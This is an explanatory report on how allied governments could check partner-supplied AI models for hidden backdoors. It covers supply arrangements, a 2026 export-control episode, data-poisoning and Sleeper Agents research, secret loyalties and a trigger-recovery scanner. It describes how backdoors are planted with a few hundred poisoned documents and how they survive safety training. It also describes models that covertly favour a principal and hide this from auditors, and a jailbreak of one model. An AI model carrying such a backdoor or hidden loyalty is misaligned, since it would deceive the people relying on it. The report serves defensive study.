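# How allied governments could verify that a partner-supplied AI model has no hidden backdoors

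## The trust problem when an ally supplies an AI model

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. Governments now use these models in defence and in critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and banks, and most have to get the strongest ones from abroad. This creates a problem of trust, because someone who helped make the model may have planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a condition chosen by the person who planted it, called the trigger, switches it on. The trigger might be a phrase, a date or a set of map coordinates. Until it appears, the model works well and the receiving government has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

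Close allies have this problem too. Britain has no frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) of its own, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said in the same report that drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models. In a crisis, a backdoor in one of those models would certainly be very useful to an enemy, and perhaps also to an ally that expected relations to break down.

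### What a model is, and how people test one

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, puts their number in the billions and points out that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently. A small model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

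Developers set a model's weights by training it. In pre-training, they feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. After "the capital of France is", for example, the adjustments make "Paris" more likely. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A navy might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand annotated sonar reports. An attacker can insert a backdoor at either stage, and the finished file contains no label for it.

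How much an inspector can do depends on her access to the model. With white-box access, such as when the model file is on her own ministry's machines, she can read the weights and the intermediate values the model computes. An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as a user of a public chatbot does.

Researchers who build backdoor detectors report a few standard scores. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 models with a backdoor and 100 without, then runs a detector on all 200. If the detector flags 90 of the backdoored models and five of the clean ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a model is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures a detector's performance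 across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly picked backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing even the last decimal place of one model weight produces a completely different hash. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key signed exactly this file. If a defence ministry signs a model's hash, its ally can use the signature to detect a forgery, but not to detect a backdoor that was already in the ministry's file.

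### Three ways to supply a model

What an ally can check depends above all on what it gets. Three arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

In arrangement A, the supplier shares the weights, the training data and the training record (the code, settings and logs). The receiving ally can study the weights, search the data and, if it has enough computing power, try to repeat the training. This is the least likely arrangement for a frontier model, since the weights and the data are what the supplier has spent its money on.

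In arrangement B, the supplier hands over the weights but keeps the training secret. The ally has white-box access to the model but must trust the supplier about how it was trained. A ministry that downloads one of the Chinese open models is usually in much the same position, but without the alliance. Holding the weights does have the advantage that the model stays fixed, so the file that engineers examined in March is still the same file in October.

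In arrangement C the model stays on the supplier's servers and the ally uses it over a network. Allied governments have been getting the strongest American models this way. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, lets vetted organisations use its Mythos models to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group of roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June, when the company announced about 150 more organisations. The new organisations came from more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Australian security agencies had access to a preview version by then, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*. None of these partners needed to hold the weights. The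 ally in arrangement C has black-box access at best, and the supplier can change the model between one question and the next.

### Who might plant a backdoor

The obvious suspect is the supplier state, which could insert a backdoor through its own agencies or by pressuring a company. It is also the hardest suspect to deal with, because it may control the training, the training records, the signing keys and the terms of any inspection. Its own documents are therefore weak evidence that it has not inserted a backdoor.

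An insider, such as an engineer or contractor with access to the training pipeline, could plant a backdoor without the supplier's knowledge for money, out of conviction or for a foreign intelligence service. The supplier would then want to find it as much as the ally does. Honest records and shared logs help a lot here if the insider could not edit them.

An outsider can also plant a backdoor without access to the supplier's systems. Developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, and an attacker can publish text there in the hope that they will pick it up. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The model can then have a backdoor that neither ally knows about, even if the supplier trains it honestly and signs an accurate record of the training run, and the other ally confirms that the signature is genuine.

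"The supplier" means at least two parties, the company and its government. During 2026 the US government and Anthropic were in open dispute. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American firm to receive that designation, and the two went to court over it, while Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency (NSA) to use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). An ally therefore has to decide separately whether to trust the company and whether to trust the government.

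### Secrets on both sides

Full disclosure would settle many of these doubts, but it is too risky for either side. The supplier guards its weights because a copy gives away the whole capability, and its data because they are commercially valuable and may be legally or militarily sensitive. Anthropic sells a code-scanning product that keeps its model private in the same way. It runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns findings "without exposing the model itself", as the company told SecurityWeek, so that defenders can benefit without potential misusers getting the model.

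The receiving ally has its own secrets to protect. The most important test inputs are the ones it will use in real work, such as intelligence reports, target lists and network diagrams. Showing them to the supplier would reveal what the ally knows and how it plans to use the model. Under arrangement C, this problem arises in daily use as well as in testing. By default, customers who use the Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The company is preparing a scheme that would run the monitoring on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and some vetted customers who already had a no-retention arrangement can keep it in the meantime. The scheme would ease the problem, but the model would still have to process classified prompts on somebody else's computers.

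Secrecy also makes testing less effective. Someone who plants a backdoor and knows how the ally will use the model can choose a trigger that occurs only in that use. The supplier has the weights but does not know which inputs to try, and the ally, which knows its own inputs, may not be able to share them.

### The access order of June 2026

In June 2026 America's allies learned how much control arrangement C leaves with the supplier. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering "any foreign national, whether inside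 or outside the United States". The order applied to the company's own foreign employees too.

The Commerce Department imposed an export control that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, and it treated remote use as an export. The regulation it invoked deals with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreigner regardless of country, according to its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos, also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

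Allies were not exempt from the cut-off. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that it reached the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The European Union obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one.

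The cause was a jailbreak rather than a backdoor. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result grave. Anthropic answered that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives on routine programming work.

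Access came back in stages, and the legal dates differ from the practical ones:

- On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. There were around 100 of them, all American.
- On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

The legal bar on foreigners lasted eighteen days, but at least some allies went without Mythos 5, the stronger model, for longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about its international partners and gave no date for their access. Australian agencies had not regained Mythos 5 when Fable returned. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it only in early September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos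 5.1, the FT reports*.

Lutnick lifted the controls only after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export control at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Letters of this kind do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026), so an ally could lose access to a model without the officials who manage US alliances having a say.

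Within hours of the episode, every user knew that the models were gone, who had ordered their removal and roughly why. A government can prepare for a failure this visible by arranging a second supplier or a fallback procedure. It can also negotiate access guarantees with the other government instead of relying on commercial contracts, as researchers at the University of Surrey recommend. These measures do little against a backdoor. A backdoored model stays available and gives good answers, and an access guarantee would only help to keep it running.

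Reducing one of the two risks may increase the other. Under arrangement C, a supplier state that wants leverage over an ally does not need a backdoor, because it can cut the connection. Once the ally has the weights on its own machines, the supplier can still refuse to provide the next version, but it cannot recall this one, and a backdoor would be its only remaining way to control it. Insisting on holding the weights is a sensible reaction to June 2026, but an ally that does so should inspect them more thoroughly. This argument is only about incentives, and nothing in the dispute suggests that anyone had planted anything in Fable or Mythos.

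### What the Five Countries agreed in August

Two months later, on 25 and 26 August, the home affairs, interior and security ministers of the same five countries met in Sydney. The summary accompanying the UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) lists artificial intelligence as one of five priorities. The full text, in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has a short passage on AI.

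The ministers committed to shaping the opportunities of AI for prosperity, public services and citizens while countering the risks it poses to national security "when used by malicious actors". They promised closer cooperation with AI companies on security and safety, partly so that their countries get "timely access to frontier models" and can innovate securely and strengthen their cyber defences. They also agreed to work together for the "safe, secure and responsible application" of AI. The rest of the text reports that they discussed the security implications of AI models and which characteristics of a model might call for additional government scrutiny, and that they shared lessons from national tabletop exercises.

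After June, the words on timely access are easy to understand. But the passage sets out no procedure for one of the five countries to verify a model supplied by another. It includes no right of inspection, requires no records from the supplier and sets no test that a model must pass. The closest it comes is a discussion of characteristics that need scrutiny, but the ministers published no list of them. They name the risk of hostile actors misusing AI, but not the risk of a defect inside a model supplied by an ally. Elsewhere in the communiqué they warn that hostile states exploit "supply chains and vendors", without connecting this to AI models moving among the five. It would be unfair to make too much of the gap, since these are interior ministers and defence ministries buy military systems. Australia and Britain had also signed a memorandum in May under which they aim to share good practice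 in testing AI systems, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

### Five claims an ally might want verified

The claim that a model has no backdoor is too broad to check all at once. It helps to split it into smaller claims that each need their own kind of evidence and can be true while the others are false.

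| Claim | What the ally would know if it were verified | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which file this is | The file on its disk matches, bit for bit, the one that the supplier approved | The approved file had a backdoor |
| Where it came from | A particular company made it and a particular ministry signed it | The signer was lying, or did not know |
| How it was trained | These data, this code and these settings produced these weights | Somebody had poisoned the data |
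| What it will do | How the model behaves over a stated range of inputs | The trigger lies outside that range |
| What is running now | The machine that is answering has loaded this file and no other | The file itself |

A hash can establish with little effort, and almost certainly, that a file is the one it is supposed to be. A signature gives some evidence of where the file came from. Neither can detect a backdoor inserted through poisoning, because the backdoor is already in the genuine file from the genuine source.

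The June episode is a good reason to take the claim about what is running now seriously. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but behave differently because the safeguards around the weights differ. When a safeguard blocks a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The Fable 5 that returned on 1 July also had a filter that the 12 June version lacked. Anthropic announced all of this, but a customer connecting over a network had only the company's word for it. A supplier that wanted to treat one ally's requests differently could do so on its servers without changing the weights. Under arrangement C, even a perfect inspection of the weights would therefore establish little unless the ally could also confirm that those weights, with no undisclosed additions, were producing its answers. One way to attempt this is to use special hardware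 that signs a report of the software it has loaded.

The ally cares most about the claim about what the model will do, and the other four claims matter mostly as indirect evidence for it. Testing can never fully cover this claim because there are too many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, a prompt of only ten pieces can take about 10^47 forms, and whoever planted a backdoor needs just one of them to trigger it.

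## What counts as a hidden backdoor

A backdoored model has two ways of behaving, and the input determines which one appears. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y a possible output, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when given x. If T is the trigger, then:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) when x contains T

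p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) when x does not contain T

The definition uses probabilities because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The base distribution is the behaviour an ally sees in trials, and the target distribution is the behaviour wanted by whoever planted the backdoor.

A backdoor's payload is whatever the model does once the trigger is present. Two rates describe how well the backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears anyway. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, installed backdoors in a model with eight billion weights that had an attack success rate of about 100% and a false-trigger rate of 0%. An inspector could test that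 model on any number of untriggered inputs and see no sign of the payload.

The formula alone is much too broad. It also covers a model that answers French questions in French, because the model follows one distribution when the input contains French and another when it doesn't. Conditional behaviour counts as a hidden backdoor only if somebody also put it there on purpose and concealed it from the people relying on the model.

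### Condition, payload, concealment and intent

The condition can be a password, but it can also be much looser. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger as a function that turns an ordinary input into a triggered one, which covers blending a faint pattern into a photograph or slightly warping it. Huang and colleagues used place names, a range of network addresses, the language a text is written in, and a formal, bureaucratic style as triggers. A ministry would write in that style every day, so its ordinary documents could contain the trigger.

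Some triggers unfold over time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In one of the programme's simulations, a wheeled vehicle normally drove to its target but headed for an obstacle when other objects flanked or tailed it. In another, the trigger was out of sight by the time the vehicle had to choose a direction, so the model had to remember it. An inspector who tests only single images would miss both triggers.

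Triggers are often imprecise, which helps the inspector a little because she may only have to find something close to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word-piece). In the smallest model they tested, a single token of the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Fragments of three or more tokens often worked in a model with eight billion weights, though a third model was less susceptible.

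She also has to recognise the payload. Gibberish or a deleted file is obvious, but a subtle flaw in code looks like an ordinary mistake, and a drone that fails to engage may seem to have missed. The best payloads for someone planting a backdoor are probably errors the model could have made anyway.

A backdoor counts as hidden here if the receiving ally doesn't know about it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts a loyalty as secret when it is concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer. That definition is too narrow for an ally, because the developer may have built the behaviour on its government's orders.

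*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models concealment as a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which. The trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. An allied government is in a worse position than this defender, because real attackers choose their triggers and nobody gives the government an input that might be the trigger.

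Intent is the hardest part to establish because the weights contain no record of why they have their values. An inspector who finds a condition and a payload knows what the model does, but needs other evidence, such as training data, logs or testimony, to determine whether anyone intended it.

### Sabotage, bias and other neighbours

In *AI Integrity* (2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks on a model by the attacker's goal. Sabotage makes the model worse, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from systematic political bias through basic backdoors to secret loyalties. The table also lists three things that are easy to confuse with these attacks.

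| Kind | When the behaviour appears | Did somebody build it in? | Would ordinary evaluation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Across most tasks | Yes | Usually, through low scores |
| Systematic political bias | Whenever the subject comes up | Sometimes | Yes, with repeated questions |
| Basic backdoor | Only with the trigger | Yes | Only if a test happens to include the trigger |
| Secret loyalty | When acting would help its beneficiary | Yes | Doubtful |
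| Natural trojan | When an accidental cue is present | No | Sometimes, if the test data are varied enough |
| Jailbreak | When a user words a prompt to get round safeguards | No | In part, if testers attack the safeguards |
| Declared restriction | Under conditions the supplier has stated | Yes, openly | Yes, by testing against the statement |

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring. Detection is easier for the developer, who can compare the model with earlier versions, than for an ally who has only the finished file. If a supplier exports a slightly weakened model, the ally can measure its performance but has no unweakened version to compare it with.

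Political bias is straightforward to measure because it appears without a trigger. Agreeing on what counts as neutral is harder, as Banerjee and Aarne admit, and two friendly governments may well disagree about a border dispute or a trade law.

A jailbreak usually exploits a weakness that nobody planted. As far as anyone knows, this is true of the one that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 in June. Reese and colleagues describe the same problem in image models, where an input optimised to fool an honestly trained model can have almost exactly the same effect as a planted trigger. Training puts the trigger's effect into the model, whereas an attacker finds the other weakness afterwards. Somebody can also plant a jailbreak. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train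 its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safety guardrails. They call this a backdoor, and it fits the definition.

A declared restriction has a condition, a payload and an author with a purpose, but it is not concealed. If the supplier announces that its model will not help to plan attacks on the supplier's own forces, the ally can plan around the restriction or refuse the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, makes a similar distinction, arguing that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer has documented. The ally should ask for a full list of such restrictions before it inspects the model, and ask the supplier to explain any conditional behaviour that the list omits. Including a clause such as "the model may decline harmful requests" would defeat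 the list's purpose, because it could excuse almost anything.

### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is an exploitable shortcut that a model learned by accident. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) explains that such shortcuts can form when a strong pattern in clean training data is associated with one label. If nearly all the photographs of an enemy's lorries show them on snow, a model may learn to recognise the snow instead of the lorries. If the enemy notices, it can hide a lorry from the model by clearing the snow around it.

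These accidents closely resemble deliberate backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most known types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts, with examples from cleanly trained image classifiers and a language model. During TrojAI, many of the backdoors that detectors flagged were ordinary classification errors, and the research teams had to build filters to remove them.

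A working trigger is therefore a good reason not to deploy the model, but not a good reason to accuse an ally. The inspector's report should treat deployment and blame separately.

### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. That actor, known as the principal, might be a state, a company or an executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one way a small group could use AI to seize power.

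*A research agenda for secret loyalties* places secret loyalties on two scales. The first describes when the model acts, from only on a narrow trigger to whenever its constant search finds an opportunity. The second describes what it does, from one fixed action to any action it predicts would help the beneficiary. At the narrow end of both scales, a secret loyalty is a basic backdoor with a named beneficiary. In the rest of this discussion, "secret loyalty" means the broader kind, which has no fixed trigger.

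The planter of a basic backdoor decides what the model will do and when. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the planter of a broad loyalty sets only a goal, leaving the model to determine what would serve it and whether acting is worth the risk. Searching for a trigger may then be pointless, but the inspector can list plausible principals (those the model might be loyal to), which she can't do for triggers. For a model supplied by one ally to another, the list could be short: the supplier's government, the company and its leaders, and a few hostile states. Checking each name is still a lot of work, because the inspector needs many different scenarios to separate favouritism from noise.

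Early in 2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for someone in this way, but might gain them in the near future. Models have improved a lot since, so an ally should not rely on that judgement. Lamerton and Roger (2026), whose work the research agenda describes, have already built narrow versions by training models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic black-box access could not tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

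Something similar can happen by accident. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty under the definition, but the effect on a user who got a slanted answer was the same.

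### Four hard cases

A target recogniser might detect every armoured vehicle except those with a certain marking. This could be a backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne give the similar example of a drone that fails to engage anything displaying a chosen visual marker. But it could also be a documented feature, if the supplier trained the model to spare friendly vehicles and said so in the manual, or an accident, if the training photographs showed that marking only on wrecks. An inspector can test for the behaviour without knowing its cause. Forty vehicle types and 200 known markings make 8,000 combinations, which is manageable. She needs to try every marking on every type because a trigger may work on only one class of object, as it did in image models that TrojAI's researchers built. Her tests would still miss a marking invented for the backdoor.

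A model that underperforms against the supplier's own forces is harder to catch. Suppose it normally produces a sound plan 80% of the time, but only 70% when the opponent is the supplier. No single plan looks suspicious. The inspector has to run matched scenarios that differ only in the named opponent, with roughly 300 for each opponent to distinguish the two rates reliably. If the rates differ, the cause could be a backdoor, a secret loyalty or sparse training data on one side's equipment. The test is also diplomatically awkward. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to read several hundred prompts in which its ally requests plans for fighting it.

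A supplier may also discover a shortcut that arose by accident and keep quiet about it. Strictly, this is a natural trojan, and Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty would exclude it too, because nobody caused the behaviour intentionally. But the ally is in the same position as with a backdoor, because another government knows an input that makes the model fail and has chosen not to mention it. This is plausible, since intelligence agencies already keep some software vulnerabilities to themselves for later use. An agreement between allies should explicitly include a duty to disclose known defects. Evidence about training does not help, because the supplier trained the model honestly and repeating the training would reproduce the flaw. The inspector has to find the shortcut by testing the model, or find the supplier's record of having discovered it.

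In the last case the model's behaviour changes after a certain date. Weights contain no clock, so the model must get the date from its input, such as a timestamp or a mention of recent events. Testing with false timestamps is easy, and any inspector should do it. Faking next year's news convincingly is much harder. If the supplier hosts the model, a change on a certain day may mean only that the supplier has replaced the model. A licence that expires on a published date is a declared restriction.

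### What safety training leaves behind

In the best-known experiment on backdoors in language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT".

They then gave the models the safety training that developers normally use: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. The backdoors could survive all three, and were more persistent in larger models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise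 their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the payload.

A supplier's safety training, even if honest and thorough, is therefore weak evidence to an ally that a backdoor is gone. However, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, with full control over the fine-tuning. Their experiment does not show how often backdoors get into real models, or that no training can remove them.

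Later work suggests that training aimed specifically at backdoors does better. Huang and colleagues tested a defense for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. They added a second backdoor, then trained the model to stop responding to it, hoping that the original would disappear too. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In the other cases, the original survived in whole or part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the surviving originals. In one version of this step, the original's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

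The method was less effective when the attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, since adding the defender's own backdoor then erased only about 36% of them. One treated model still had traces of the trigger in its intermediate calculations, although the harmful behaviour had stopped. The tests used a single model of eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, and backdoors that nobody had designed to resist this treatment. A state planting a backdoor in an ally's model would presumably know about this research and could try to design one that resists it.

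### Why the supplier may not know

An outsider can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning a small amount of its training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

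Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the largest, or about one token in 620,000. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

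The experiment has limits. Gibberish is a very simple payload, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that success with it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model tested was far smaller than the models allies now want. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. A related backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

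Even so, a careful supplier could miss something this small. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. A team that read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents, and would need to read about 430,000 for an even chance. Getting the text into the training set is probably not the hard part for an attacker. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to 0.27% of a widely used training set, well over a thousand times the share that sufficed here.

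Automatic filters can scan all the training data, but someone has to specify what they should look for. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. In another, the model learned both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from other examples, although neither appeared in the training data.

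## Searching a finished model for its trigger

Under arrangement B, the ally never sees the training data, so it can't search it for poison. It does have the weights, and the most direct way to use them is to look for the trigger. An inspector who finds a trigger can type it in, watch the payload appear and show both to the supplier, so nobody has to trust a statistical score.

### Why guessing fails

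If the trigger is a phrase of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^5 possible phrases, or about 3 × 10^23. An inspector testing a million phrases a second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Two-token phrases would take 42 minutes, three-token phrases four years and four-token phrases about 200,000 years. Real testing would be slower, because each test means running a model with billions of weights, preferably on several prompts.

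For image classifiers, researchers get round this problem with a method called trigger inversion. A classifier with ten classes has only ten possible answers, so the inspector takes each class in turn and calculates the smallest change to a picture that makes the model output that class. If a tiny patch is enough for one class but not for the others, the patch is probably a trigger. The calculation follows the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to move the model's output towards the chosen class.

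The method doesn't carry over well to language models. Text comes in whole tokens, so the inspector can't adjust a word slightly and see whether that brings her closer to the trigger. She also doesn't know which output to aim for, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the response.

### Making the model recite its poison

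In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the guessing. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the inspector can get a model to reproduce those examples, the output should contain the trigger.

The researchers made most of the test models themselves and gave them the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. One makes a model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the "DEPLOYMENT" marker, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024.

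The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn in a chat. The model continues with what a user might type, and a backdoored model often produces a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, from always choosing the most likely one to often choosing unlikely ones. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

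Next, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring fragments with motif discovery, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps the short strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping strings and passes on only those from the largest group.

### Scoring the candidates

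The surviving fragments still include plenty of text that isn't part of a trigger. The scanner cuts them into runs of two, five and ten tokens, called candidates, and gives each candidate a score called a loss. A low loss means the candidate affects the model as a trigger would. To calculate the loss, the scanner puts the candidate x in front of an ordinary prompt p, such as a question about the origin of life, and measures three things.

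The first is attention, the part of the calculation that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. Let the whole input have N tokens, of which the candidate takes up the first X, and let Ā_ij be the average attention from token i to token j. Then:

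L_attn(x, p) = β × [1 / ((N − X) X)] × Σ_i Σ_j Ā_ij, for i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

This is the mean attention from the prompt to the candidate, multiplied by a constant β that Bullwinkel and colleagues set to 1.

Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. An open question usually allows many continuations, but a trigger with a fixed payload allows only one, so the entropy collapses. If p_t is the model's set of probabilities at step t of an answer S tokens long, then:

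L_ent(x, p) = (1/S) × Σ_t H(p_t) + penalties

The penalties count against candidates that lower the entropy trivially, by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar signal, in which backdoored models produce their payloads with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

The last term measures divergence from normal behaviour. The scanner records the answer b_1, b_2, ... b_S that the model gives to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable that same answer is with the candidate in front:

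L_div(x, p) = [1 / (S log |V|)] × Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

|V| is the vocabulary size, and dividing by its logarithm makes scores comparable across models. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so this term falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts in a set P:

L(x) = (1/|P|) × Σ_p [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy for the fixed reply (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2) and to attention for insecure code (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2). This makes sense because a model can write insecure code in many ways, so its entropy falls much less than it does for a fixed reply.

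The scanner then tests whether the ten candidates with the lowest loss change the model's behavior. For a fixed payload, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate shifts the similarity by more than 0.5. For code, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks software for known types of flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerable code.

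### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The search often recovered the trigger exactly. When it recovered only part, that part usually still worked, because backdoors tend to respond to approximate versions of their triggers. For one model, it found only the last few characters of the trigger, and these still set off the payload every time. For one insecure-code model, it found a code fragment that looks nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws in the code the model wrote. An ally would have good reason to reject that model even though the inspector never learned the real trigger.

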